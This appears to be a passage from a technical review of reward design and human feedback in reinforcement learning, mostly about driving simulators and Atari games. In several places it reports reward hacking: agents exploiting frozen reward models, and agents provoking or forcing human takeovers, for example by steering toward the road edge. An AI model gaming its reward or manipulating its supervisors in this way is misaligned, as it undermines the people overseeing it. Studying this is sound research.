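The reward formula that Peng and colleagues print for their MetaDrive experiments has a collision term of 1 with a coefficient of +5, so a crash would add 5 points. MetaDrive's code subtracts 5, and since Peng and colleagues say they follow the default scheme, the plus sign is almost certainly a slip. At 1 point per metre, the penalty cancels the reward for five metres of progress. It also replaces whatever the car would have earned in that step, so the total loss at 80 km/h is about 7.3 points. When Peng and colleagues train agents by reinforcement learning alone, they subtract a further 1 point per crash to make the comparison fair with safe-learning methods that receive a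 separate signal for crashes.

Whether a crash ends the drive matters more than the exact penalty. In MetaDrive's default environment, a crash ends the drive, so a car that crashes halfway also loses the points for the rest of its route and the arrival bonus. In the safety version, which Peng and colleagues used, the car can continue. MetaDrive's designers explain that ending episodes too often would make training too hard. A car that hits one obstacle and still arrives loses only about 2% of its points if the simulator registers the contact for a single step.

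The reward leaves out speed limits, traffic lights and right of way, as well as passenger comfort and following distance. The only traffic violations it covers are driving off the road, which it penalizes, and driving the wrong way, which reverses the reward for progress. It has no penalty for near misses, a weakness that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out in simple collision penalties generally. The penalty for hitting a traffic cone is 5 points, the same as for hitting another car. In scenes with pedestrians, hitting one ends the drive but has no penalty of its own.

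The reward function in MetaDrive's environment for recorded traffic scenarios has more terms. It penalises sharp steering at speed, pointing the wrong way and straying from the recorded path. But the penalty for hitting a person is 1 point, the same as for driving on a solid lane line.

Some users have filled these gaps. The developers of ALF, a reinforcement learning library, added an extra 20-point penalty for hitting another vehicle in MetaDrive. Even with this penalty, a car that crashed halfway would earn about 132 points, so the parked car would still come last. The developers also wrote comfort terms for harsh braking and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). At speeds below 15 metres per second, they count braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable.

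### The designers' reply

Thirteen of the 19 publications in the driving audit used reward shaping. They rewarded not only outcomes but also behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. Shaping can discourage good driving, as when a penalty for changing lanes gives the car a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed any guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping, that the best policy would stay the same.

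Designers can reply that these terms are meant to help the agent learn. If the only reward comes at the destination, an untrained agent that never gets there learns almost nothing. According to a comment in MetaDrive's code, for example, a car trained without the optional lane-centring term can learn to overtake but fail to keep its lane.

Small crash penalties have a similar defence. If the penalty is large, an agent that crashes on most of its early drives may correctly learn that staying still is better, and then it never gets the practice it needs. The highway-env environment forbids negative rewards to avoid the opposite problem. According to its *Rewards*, an agent that expects only losses may crash on purpose to end the episode. *Rewards* also states that shifting all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but this isn't true when drives differ in length.

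Knox and colleagues accept that harsh penalties can stall learning. They suggest fixing the true penalty at the desired level of risk, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the agent improves. Starting from a policy that can already drive would also help, but they did not test either remedy. When a person demonstrates or corrects the driving, the agent already has help with learning, so there is less reason to use permanent shaping terms. Those terms still affect which policy is best.

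Inspection shows what a reward favours, but a trained agent may behave quite differently. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers would have noticed them during trial and error and adjusted the reward. MetaDrive's written reward penalises crashes only lightly, but agents that Peng and colleagues trained on it with the TD3 algorithm crashed 0.47 times per test drive, close to the 0.39 in the human demonstrations. The agents reached the destination on 70% of drives, against 97% in the demonstrations.

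### Rewards written by trial and error

Researchers from eight of the closely studied papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the agent behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined what this process produces. They recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning from four US research universities: 17 PhD students, 12 master's students or advanced undergraduates, and one postdoctoral researcher.

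Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, where food and water are in different corners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have solved the task by giving the agent 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, but 29 of the 30 used shaping.

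Sixteen of the 30 rewards encoded the wrong task, meaning the best policy for the participant's reward did worse on the stated goal in at least one layout of food and water. Most of these failures appeared only in the harder layouts. Twenty-five rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners, as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward function gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. When food and water were far apart, the agent's best policy was to stay hungry beside the water and collect 0.5 points on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty again, so the trip isn't worth the risk.

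Twenty-five participants chose at least some values by asking how good each situation was. Only nine mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might return to a situation many times. This is the same error as rewarding an agent for being in a promising state, but here experts made it while writing a reward by hand.

Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward works well with one algorithm or group of settings but poorly with others. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. One participant's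 discarded reward scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

That measure is generous, because the threshold amounts to four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode and a single algorithm is enough. The measure also doesn't account for whether the submitted reward worked better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen a poor reward.

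A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true goal. They then changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. When they changed the learning rate, the correlation was 0.11. A reward function that one team has tuned may therefore work poorly for another team using different settings.

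This study measured success against a written goal that the participants knew. Their errors show how hard it is to turn a known goal into a reward, even in a tiny world, but not how far designers and users disagree about the goal. Students with an hour may also do worse than a team that works on one reward for months.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

The crash check gives only a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which measures how far a reward agrees with a person's choices. The person compares pairs of drives, or pairs of gambles over drives, and the researchers check whether the reward puts each pair in the same order:

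coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for full agreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if all the drives start the same way.

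A person might rank four MetaDrive outcomes, from best to worst, as a completed trip, a parked car, a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing halfway, and a certain crash halfway. Their returns are about 323, 0, 306 and 152. Ranking by return reverses two of the six pairs, because both the gamble and the crash have higher returns than parking. The coefficient is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Raising the crash penalty to 200 points would put the crash below parking and lift the coefficient to 0.67. The penalty would have to exceed about 3,070 to put the gamble below parking too and bring the coefficient to 1.

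Every pair counts equally, so ranking a drive that is certain to crash above a parked car lowers the reward's score no more than swapping two drives that the person finds almost equally good. The discount factor can also change the score, so *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) scores a reward and its discount factor together. Without discounting, MetaDrive's reward gives the slow, safe drive a much higher return than the fast one that crashes halfway, but at γ = 0.99 the order reverses.

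Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners selected reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, with and without seeing the coefficient's scores. With the scores, their success rate in picking rewards that produced well-performing agents rose by 41%, and they reported a workload 1.5 times lower. Nine of the 11 preferred having the scores. The improvements were statistically significant, but the group was small, and the participants chose among rewards instead of writing their own.

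The score also depends on which drives people compare. For instance, the trajectories in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* come from an agent training on the true reward, so they may not show the loopholes that an agent trained on the learned reward would find.

A high coefficient is useful to a designer only if it predicts which trained agents people will prefer. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested this in a racing game with a dataset of 400 preferences. The coefficient predicted preferences reliably only once the dataset reached a certain size. The main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so filtering rewards by their coefficient probably did little to improve the results.

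## Comparing people's judgements with the environment's score

Ranking a few drives shows whether a reward and a person agree on those drives, but not how an agent will behave after training. To find that out, researchers can train the same agent separately on the native reward, on comparisons from a simulated annotator that picks the clip with the higher total native reward, and on people's comparisons. The difference between the first two results shows what the agent loses by learning from comparisons instead of the reward itself, and the difference between the last two shows what changes when people make the comparisons.

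### Robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested learning from human preferences on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors did most of the labelling. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared clips of one to two seconds, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers judged every agent's success by the environment's built-in reward.

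On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as agents trained on the native reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, which always agreed with the native reward, agents scored slightly higher on that reward than agents trained on it directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

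For each Atari game, the agent learned from 5,500 human labels. These usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human labels clearly failed on Q*bert, where the agent never got past the first level. With synthetic labels, it eventually came close to the agent trained on the native reward. The short clips of Q*bert may have been too confusing for people to judge.

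Agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The native reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels also did better than those trained on the native reward. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but people preferred clips with any progress towards passing one. A different algorithm, DQN, reached comparable scores from the native reward, so people's labels seem to have made the game easier to learn rather than corrected its goal. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

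The standard robotics rewards penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), which people can't see in a video. The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* explains that this made the rewards a poor match for human preferences, so the researchers removed the penalty before making the comparison. They also hid the Atari scores and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because either could reveal the goal. The close match on the robotics tasks is therefore between people's judgements and a reward that had been adjusted to what people could see.

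In a separate experiment, people set the goal, which was to keep a car in the game Enduro level with other cars instead of passing them. After training on about 1,300 comparisons, the agent did this for much of the episode. A simulated annotator using the game's score could not have taught it to do so.

### Nine games with demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of an expert game tester playing. The agent first imitated the recordings, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips. Each clip lasted 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and the largest runs used 6,800 labels. Most runs used a simulated annotator, but some used contractors, who were told to judge only what the clips showed. The researchers again measured performance by the game's score.

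| Game | Human labels compared with synthetic ones | Explanation from Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Better | People probably rewarded helpful intermediate steps |
| Breakout, Pong | Clearly worse | People put hitting the ball ahead of scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | People punished deaths, and labelling mistakes did more harm |
| Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Q*bert, Seaquest | Similar | In Hero and Q*bert, people missed small differences in score, which mattered little over longer periods |

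In Pong and Breakout, the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the score has no penalty for dying, punishing deaths produced a passive agent. These labels conflicted with the score, but the contractors may only have been trying to help the agent score more, since staying alive and hitting the ball usually do that. Nobody asked whether they would prefer a passive player. As with the agent that stayed on the ladder, the reward model may have treated behaviour that people approved of as a means as if it were the goal.

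Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues added errors at this rate to synthetic labels and found little effect in most games, but significantly worse performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few comparisons contain information about what earns points.

Even with correct labels, an agent can score far below one trained on the native reward. In Seaquest, an agent trained on demonstrations, synthetic labels and extra labels that automatically preferred the expert's clips scored 500, compared with 12,400 for one trained on demonstrations and the native reward. One cause was that the agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface, because the penalty for the game ending was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time it gained by staying under water. Comparisons also didn't show how much more rescuing divers was worth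 than shooting enemies. The native reward gave the higher score in seven of the nine games, but it also provided far more feedback, since the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons sometimes hurt performance. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation seriously reduced performance unless the researchers also used the automatic labels. In Enduro, the demonstrations lowered performance because the expert averaged only 641 points. An agent without demonstrations scored about 1,600 with the full set of labels, while one with demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 1,200.

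Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the annotator could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, and the researchers found no persistent reward hacking. The frozen models apparently came from runs with synthetic labels, so the hacking could occur even without people disagreeing with the score.

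### Crowdsourced labels

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 crowd workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics and collected 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks. They then trained agents on fixed recordings of behaviour, using rewards from each of the three sources. The table shows the averages for IQL, one of their algorithms. The first three rows use the simpler of two reward models and a scale on which an expert scores 100.

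| Tasks | Native reward | Simulated annotator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Maze navigation | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (success rate) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

In each of five Atari games, agents trained on the crowd's labels had higher average scores than agents trained on synthetic labels, but in three games the difference was within the spread across runs. In Breakout, agents scored 33.5 points with the crowd's labels, 3.0 with synthetic labels and 79.9 with the native reward.

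The driving average combines scenarios with very different results. In a left turn across an intersection, the agent trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, against 53% for the agent trained on the native reward. On a straight road, it did worse than the native-reward agent, succeeding 62% of the time against 71%. Yuan and colleagues describe its driving as more conservative and rule-following. It was slower on the straight road but slightly faster in the left turn. Differences in comfort were small compared with the spread across runs.

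The crowd workers also followed detailed instructions. For driving on a straight road, they first had to favour a car that arrived or avoided a crash, then the faster car if the average speeds differed by more than 3 metres per second, and then the car that stayed in the target lane. For several Atari games, they were told that the clip with more points was better. The researchers discarded labels that matched too few expert answers, which helped raise agreement with experts in the left-turn task to 98%. This removes careless work, but it would also remove the answers of someone who honestly disagreed. The results therefore show how well crowd workers can communicate a goal the researchers gave them, but are much weaker evidence of what the workers themselves would want from a car. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they still evaluated agents with predefined rewards.

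The user study in *CRED* (2026) has the same limit, because the participants did not choose the goal. Their task instructions were chosen to define a ground-truth reward, and the rewards learned for a tabletop robot had a median correlation of 0.97 with it. This is good evidence that the method works.

### Labels generated from the native reward

Simulated annotators are popular because collecting human answers for every new algorithm is slow. Lee, Smith and colleagues introduced the B-Pref benchmark for this reason, but they also warn that simulating people as perfect judges of the ground-truth reward is unrealistic.

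When every label comes from the native reward, the labels can't reveal where people disagree with that reward. In the three-policy example, reckless driving earns the most native reward, but people like it least. A simulated annotator comparing whole drives would choose the reckless one every time. An algorithm that learned perfectly from these labels would drive recklessly and get the best possible benchmark score. Adding the native reward to the learned one would also look harmless at any weight, because both rank the three drivers in the same order.

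Random errors make an annotator less accurate without changing its goal. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) altered 16% or 28% of its simulated labels to make them more like human ones. It also gave its simulated users different priorities, so the experiment can represent disagreement among users, but only the kinds the researchers programmed.

Studies that use preference labels from both people and simulated annotators find that the two differ. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found high disagreement between them on every task it checked. In one maze example, the human took into account which way the robot was heading, while the simulated annotator's label depended only on the reward in the clip. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of methods did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones,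 and advised against treating the two as interchangeable.

Researchers still often use human labels as a secondary check. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only labels derived from summed native rewards in its main experiments and tested the Uni-RLHF crowd labels separately. It suggests that labels from many people may mix several sets of preferences, which algorithms designed for a single annotator can struggle to capture.

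### Noise, short clips and different goals

People and a simulated annotator can choose different clips even when they agree about the goal. The driving reward in *Uni-RLHF* pays for distance, gives 20 points for arriving, and takes away 40 for a collision and 0.3 for each tenth of a second. Suppose a car 100 metres from its destination covers 50 metres in five seconds and hits a stopped vehicle, while another waits. Counting distance in metres and leaving out the small lane terms, the totals are:

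- crash, five-second clip: 50 − 40 − 15 = −5
- wait, five-second clip: −15
- wait, then drive 100 metres at 10 metres per second: 100 + 20 − 45 = 75

The simulated annotator prefers the crash, because the clip ends before the waiting car has earned anything. A person would probably prefer the waiting car, which also earns more native reward over the full drive if the crash ends the drive. The disagreement comes from the clip length, so longer clips would help, as would a preference model that accounts for where a clip ends. Knox and colleagues found that, with small sets of human labels, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with summed rewards.

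Label noise has a different remedy, which is to collect more labels. If everyone prefers the car that waits but 10% of the answers are random mistakes, people still choose that car in 90% of the comparisons, and more labels make the preference clearer. But if people wanted the car to wait even when not waiting earned a higher native reward over the whole drive, neither more labels nor longer clips would remove the conflict.

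A lower score with human labels may also come from the learning method. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with simulated ones. The whole gap comes from two datasets for a walking robot. On one of them, the method scored 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with simulated ones. But the human labels for that robot came from *Preference Transformer*, where an agent trained on them scored 110.1 on the same dataset. The learning method, or the number of labels it used, is a more likely cause of the drop than people's preferences.

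*Preference Transformer* shows how much the reward model can matter. On four maze tasks, agents trained from the same human labels scored an average of 20.2 with a standard reward model and 49.4 with one that could take earlier events in a clip into account. Agents trained on the native reward averaged 58.8. With only the standard model's result, a reader might have wrongly blamed most of the gap between 20.2 and 58.8 on disagreement between people and the native reward. The labellers were the study's own researchers, who knew the tasks well, so other people's labels might have led to a larger gap.

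Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, gave people less direction. They surveyed 62 participants who did not know the native rewards and had to rely on their own understanding of four tasks. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land gently, and Pendulum, where the agent balances a pole, agents trained on rewards learned from these judgements scored only slightly below those trained on simulated labels. For these two tasks, people's ideas of success broadly matched the native rewards. However, the participants judged recordings of an agent trained on the native reward, so they saw mostly behaviour that this reward had produced.

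The same method failed on the other two tasks. In FoodLava, a maze with food at the end, the learned reward covered the whole upper third of the maze, so the agent had no reason to go on to the food. In RoboCar, where a car must reach a target, the reward penalised leaving a narrow corridor, because most of the successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead. Bewley and Lecue blame such biases in the recordings. But simulated labels for the same recordings worked well in RoboCar, so the human labels or the choice of pairs to compare must also have contributed to the failure there.

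None of these studies reports asking people to compare an agent trained on their labels with one trained on the native reward. Such a comparison would show more directly which reward serves people better. In *Preference Transformer*, the researchers judged pairs of agents without knowing which was which, but all of those agents had trained on learned rewards.

### The wording of the question

People with the same goal can also give different labels because they understand the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a delivery game in which each move costs a point, a coin is worth one point and the destination is worth 50. They taught every participant the scoring, then randomly assigned them to groups of nine that saw different questions. One group saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes"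 or reflected "better decision-making". A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may have the better immediate outcome but show worse decision-making than a path towards the destination.

Asking people about immediate outcomes moved their answers towards the summed-reward model, and the shift was small but statistically significant. Asking about decision-making moved their answers towards the regret model, but that shift was not statistically significant. Agents that learned from answers to either question, using the matching preference model, behaved near-optimally more often than agents that learned from answers to the neutral question.

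In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes, but the answers shifted significantly towards the regret model instead. Stronger interventions worked more reliably in the original game. When people were shown each path's summed reward or regret, with about 40 people per group, their answers moved clearly towards the corresponding model. Training people to use either model also worked in that game. When they then labelled paths in a different game, only the training on summed rewards still had an effect, possibly because calculating regret was tiring.

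Everyone had learned the same scoring, so different goals cannot explain these shifts. The instructions in the other experiments may have had similar effects. Christiano and colleagues asked for an upright Ant, and Yuan and colleagues told their annotators to prefer a robot that walked normally over one that walked abnormally but got further. Without the exact instructions, it is hard to tell whether such labels reflect people's own preferences or the researchers' description of the task.

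## Experiments with live supervisors who take over control

A supervisor who can take over control shows the agent what she wants when she chooses, instead of answering a question about two clips, and the agent keeps learning between her corrections. Peng and colleagues designed Proxy Value Propagation to learn from such takeovers without any reward, and then tested adding the environment's native reward. The test is small, but it combines the two signals and uses real human supervisors.

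### How the method learns without a reward

During training, the supervisor holds down a button to take control. While she does, the software stores at each step both her action, which moves the car, and the action the agent would have taken. These steps go into a *human buffer*. Steps the agent drives alone go into a *novice buffer*, and neither buffer contains rewards.

The Q-network, which estimates action values, learns from two losses. The first applies to every step of a takeover:

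(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)²

It pulls the value of the supervisor's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. The second is the usual temporal-difference loss without its reward term, and it applies to the steps in both buffers:

(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

This makes the value of an action match the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so the labels spread backwards to steps that nobody labelled. With γ = 0.99, an action one step before a state worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and an action a hundred steps before it gets about 0.37. The policy then learns to pick the actions with the highest values.

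Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer. Without this balance, agents sometimes failed to learn to pull away from a standstill, which takes up only a moment of each demonstration.

When Peng and colleagues switched off the second loss, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%. In the CARLA simulator, success fell from 73% to 33% when either the balanced batches or the novice buffer was removed. The method therefore depends heavily on spreading the labels to the rest of the agent's experience.

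### Paying for takeovers and charging for them

A simpler idea would be to give the agent a reward of +1 for the human's actions and −1 for its own overridden ones. The −1 can't be used, because a temporal-difference update needs the state that followed an action, and the overridden action never happened. That leaves +1 for every step under human control. In Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, an agent trained with this reward learned to provoke takeovers. At γ = 0.99, permanent human control earns a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 0 for a flawless drive without help.

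Proxy Value Propagation avoids this because +1 is the target value of a single action rather than a reward that accumulates over time. The overridden action has a target of −1 in the same state, so the agent does better by driving as the supervisor would than by provoking her to take over.

An earlier method from the same group, HACO, had a similar problem. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, also trained driving agents without a reward. HACO raises the value of the human's action relative to the overridden one, but sets no limit on either. It therefore also charges the agent for causing a takeover. The charge applies only to the first step of each takeover:

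cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the human's)

Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the agent chooses (0.5, 0.5) and the supervisor does the opposite, (−0.5, −0.5), the cost is 2. If she reduces only the steering, to (0.3, 0.5), the cost is about 0.03.

Without this penalty, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road to make the human take over, and it never reached the destination when tested alone. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, it learned not to move at all. Li and colleagues attribute the second failure to people's reaction time. By the time a supervisor takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty then punishes the correction. Each test appears to be a single run, but both failures were total. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the same reliance on takeovers and adopts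 the same kind of penalty to prevent it.

Agents trained with the full HACO method reached the destination on 83% of test drives after 30,000 training steps, about 8,300 of them under human control. But they drove slowly and often gave way at intersections, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. Supervisors usually brake to rescue a car from a risky situation, so they brake more during takeovers than in their ordinary driving. An agent's slowness is therefore weak evidence that its supervisors wanted it to drive slowly. The extra braking is also a reason to expect the native reward to help, since that reward increases as the car makes progress.

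Peng and colleagues designed Proxy Value Propagation partly to fix HACO's jittery driving and its tendency to forget what supervisors had taught it. In their tests in MetaDrive, the input device made a large difference to HACO:

| Input device | HACO success | Proxy Value Propagation success |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 36% | 81% |
| Keyboard | 14% | 86% |
| Gamepad | 0% | 92% |

People tend to push a gamepad's stick all the way, and without a limit on the values, HACO learns these extreme actions too strongly. Li and colleagues also used a steering wheel, but their success rate was 83% rather than 36%. Results with live supervisors can evidently vary widely between studies, so small differences between single runs deserve little weight.

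### The test with the native reward

The variant with the native reward keeps the +1 and −1 labels and presumably puts the reward back into the temporal-difference loss, where rewards normally go. The MetaDrive supervisors used a keyboard. The ± figures are standard deviations across repeated runs.

| | MetaDrive, no reward | MetaDrive, with reward | CARLA, no reward | CARLA, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
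| Success rate | 85.7% ± 4 | 75.5% | 73% ± 8 | 46.7% |
| Share of route completed | – | – | 92% ± 5 | 79.3% |
| Native return | 354 ± 24 | 319 | – | – |
| Crashes per test drive | 0.90 ± 0.15 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Crashes during training | 76.8 ± 9.3 | 30 | – | – |
| Steps under human control | 14,600 | 12,800 | 6,600 | 4,400 |

Peng and colleagues conclude only that the reward brought no significant improvement, but the success rate was clearly lower with it in both simulators. Measured in standard deviations of the runs without the reward, the gap in success rate was about 2.5 in MetaDrive and 3.3 in CARLA, while the gap in native return was only about 1.4. The paper reports no repeats for the variants with the reward, so it is unknown how much those results would vary. In MetaDrive, switching from a steering wheel to a gamepad changed the success rate by 11 percentage points, about as much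 as adding the reward did. The best reason to take the drop seriously is that it appeared in both simulators.

The figures also come from each run's best checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent from some point during training. Choosing the best of many copies favours unstable training, because one good copy is enough for a high score. It would also hide a decline if the reward helped at first and then made the agent worse.

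Less human driving could also give the agent fewer examples to learn from. That is unlikely to explain the drop in MetaDrive, where the gamepad runs reached 92% success with only 7,400 human-controlled steps. This explanation is harder to rule out in CARLA, where humans drove a third less when the agent had the reward.

### Did the reward conflict with what the supervisors wanted?

The lower native return already counts against Peng and colleagues' suggestion of a mismatch between the reward and human preferences.

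The takeovers don't support the mismatch explanation either. In MetaDrive, supervisors controlled 32% of the steps when the agent had the reward and 37% when it didn't. In CARLA, they also controlled fewer steps when it had the reward. If a lack of takeovers signals approval, as Peng and colleagues assume, supervisors objected slightly less to the agent with the reward. That assumption makes sense only if supervisors choose when to step in. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), which combines a hand-written driving reward with human steering, the corrections come at regular intervals, so their number doesn't measure approval.

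Peng and colleagues also told the supervisors to reach the destination safely while following traffic rules and human preferences, and explained how the simulators calculate success. This makes disagreement over the main goal less likely, though the supervisors' preferences about comfort or speed could still have conflicted with the reward.

Results in MetaDrive give some evidence of a mismatch between the native reward and human preferences. SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, earned an average native return of 387 after a million steps, compared with 348 for the human demonstrations. But SAC reached the destination on only 82% of drives, compared with 97% for people, and crashed almost twice as often. An agent can therefore earn more reward than a human driver while driving worse by the measures people were told about. The agent trained on both labels and the native reward didn't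 show this pattern. Its return was 319, below the human figure and almost the same as the 318 that TD3, the algorithm underlying Proxy Value Propagation in MetaDrive, earned from the native reward alone after a million steps.

One version of the mismatch explanation could still be right, because the agent maximises discounted reward while the table gives the undiscounted return. An agent that drove fast and often failed to finish could have a high discounted return but a low undiscounted one. Peng and colleagues don't report the speeds or discounted returns needed to check this.

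Other researchers leave out the reward from the start. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) does so for driving and cites a survey in which 92% of expert practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% said their reward was suboptimal. Those figures are a good reason not to trust a reward on its own, but they don't show that an agent with a human supervisor would learn worse with the reward than without it.

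Peng and colleagues asked five people to rate how well agents complied with their intentions. Proxy Value Propagation scored 4.8 out of 5 and HACO scored 3.0. The published ratings don't include the variant with the native reward, although the supervisors' opinions of it would have been the most direct evidence of that reward's effect.

### Labels of 1 and values near 100

A difference in scale could explain the result even if there is no disagreement about how to drive. The following calculation, which is not from Peng and colleagues, assumes that the native reward enters the temporal-difference loss at its normal size. They describe no rescaling.

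A car at 10 metres per second covers one metre in each 0.1-second step, so it earns about 1 point per step. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.99. At the start of a 300-metre route, the value of driving well is therefore

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … ≈ 95

including the discounted bonus for arriving but leaving out the small speed bonus. The sum can't exceed 100 however long the route is. Ten metres before the destination, the value is still about 18, because the arrival bonus is close. The label for a human action is 1.

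Each human step now has two conflicting targets: the label, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If both count equally and the human's action is also the best one in the next state, the Q-network settles halfway between them:

Q(s, a_human) = ½ · [1 + (1 + 0.99 · Q(s′, a′))]

Suppose the supervisor hands back control in a state worth 95. Going back half a second from the handover, her last five actions get values of about 48, 25, 13, 8 and 5. In a long takeover, the values of her earlier actions settle near 2. An agent that drives equally well on its own gets about 95 in a similar situation.

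During the takeover, the human's action still ranks above the overridden one, which has a label of −1. But the network can go wrong when it generalises between similar situations. Suppose the agent often drives too close to slow vehicles, and the supervisor corrects it only some of the time. The uncorrected attempts have values near 95 and the corrections have values near 5, so in a similar new situation the network may favour tailgating.

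This problem disappears without the reward. The same formula gives human actions a value close to 1 during a long takeover, and exact values elsewhere cannot exceed 1. So dropping the reward may help because the labels require values of that size, regardless of what people think of the reward.

Another experiment by Peng and colleagues shows that large values can do harm without a native reward. They replaced the fixed labels with an objective that only pushes the two actions' values apart, with no limit on their size. The values grew much larger, human and agent actions became hard to tell apart, and success in CARLA fell from 73% to 27%. Mismatch with the native reward can't explain that drop, because the agent never received that reward. But the scale explanation doesn't predict that crashes during training would fall from about 77 to 30.

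### A closer test of the two explanations

In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the same labels with and without a reward, in five runs each. The main results cover seven Atari games. A simulated labeller reviewed recordings of the agent and marked better actions for at most 1% of the steps. The labeller was an agent trained on the same reward the learner received, so the labels and the reward could not reflect different goals.

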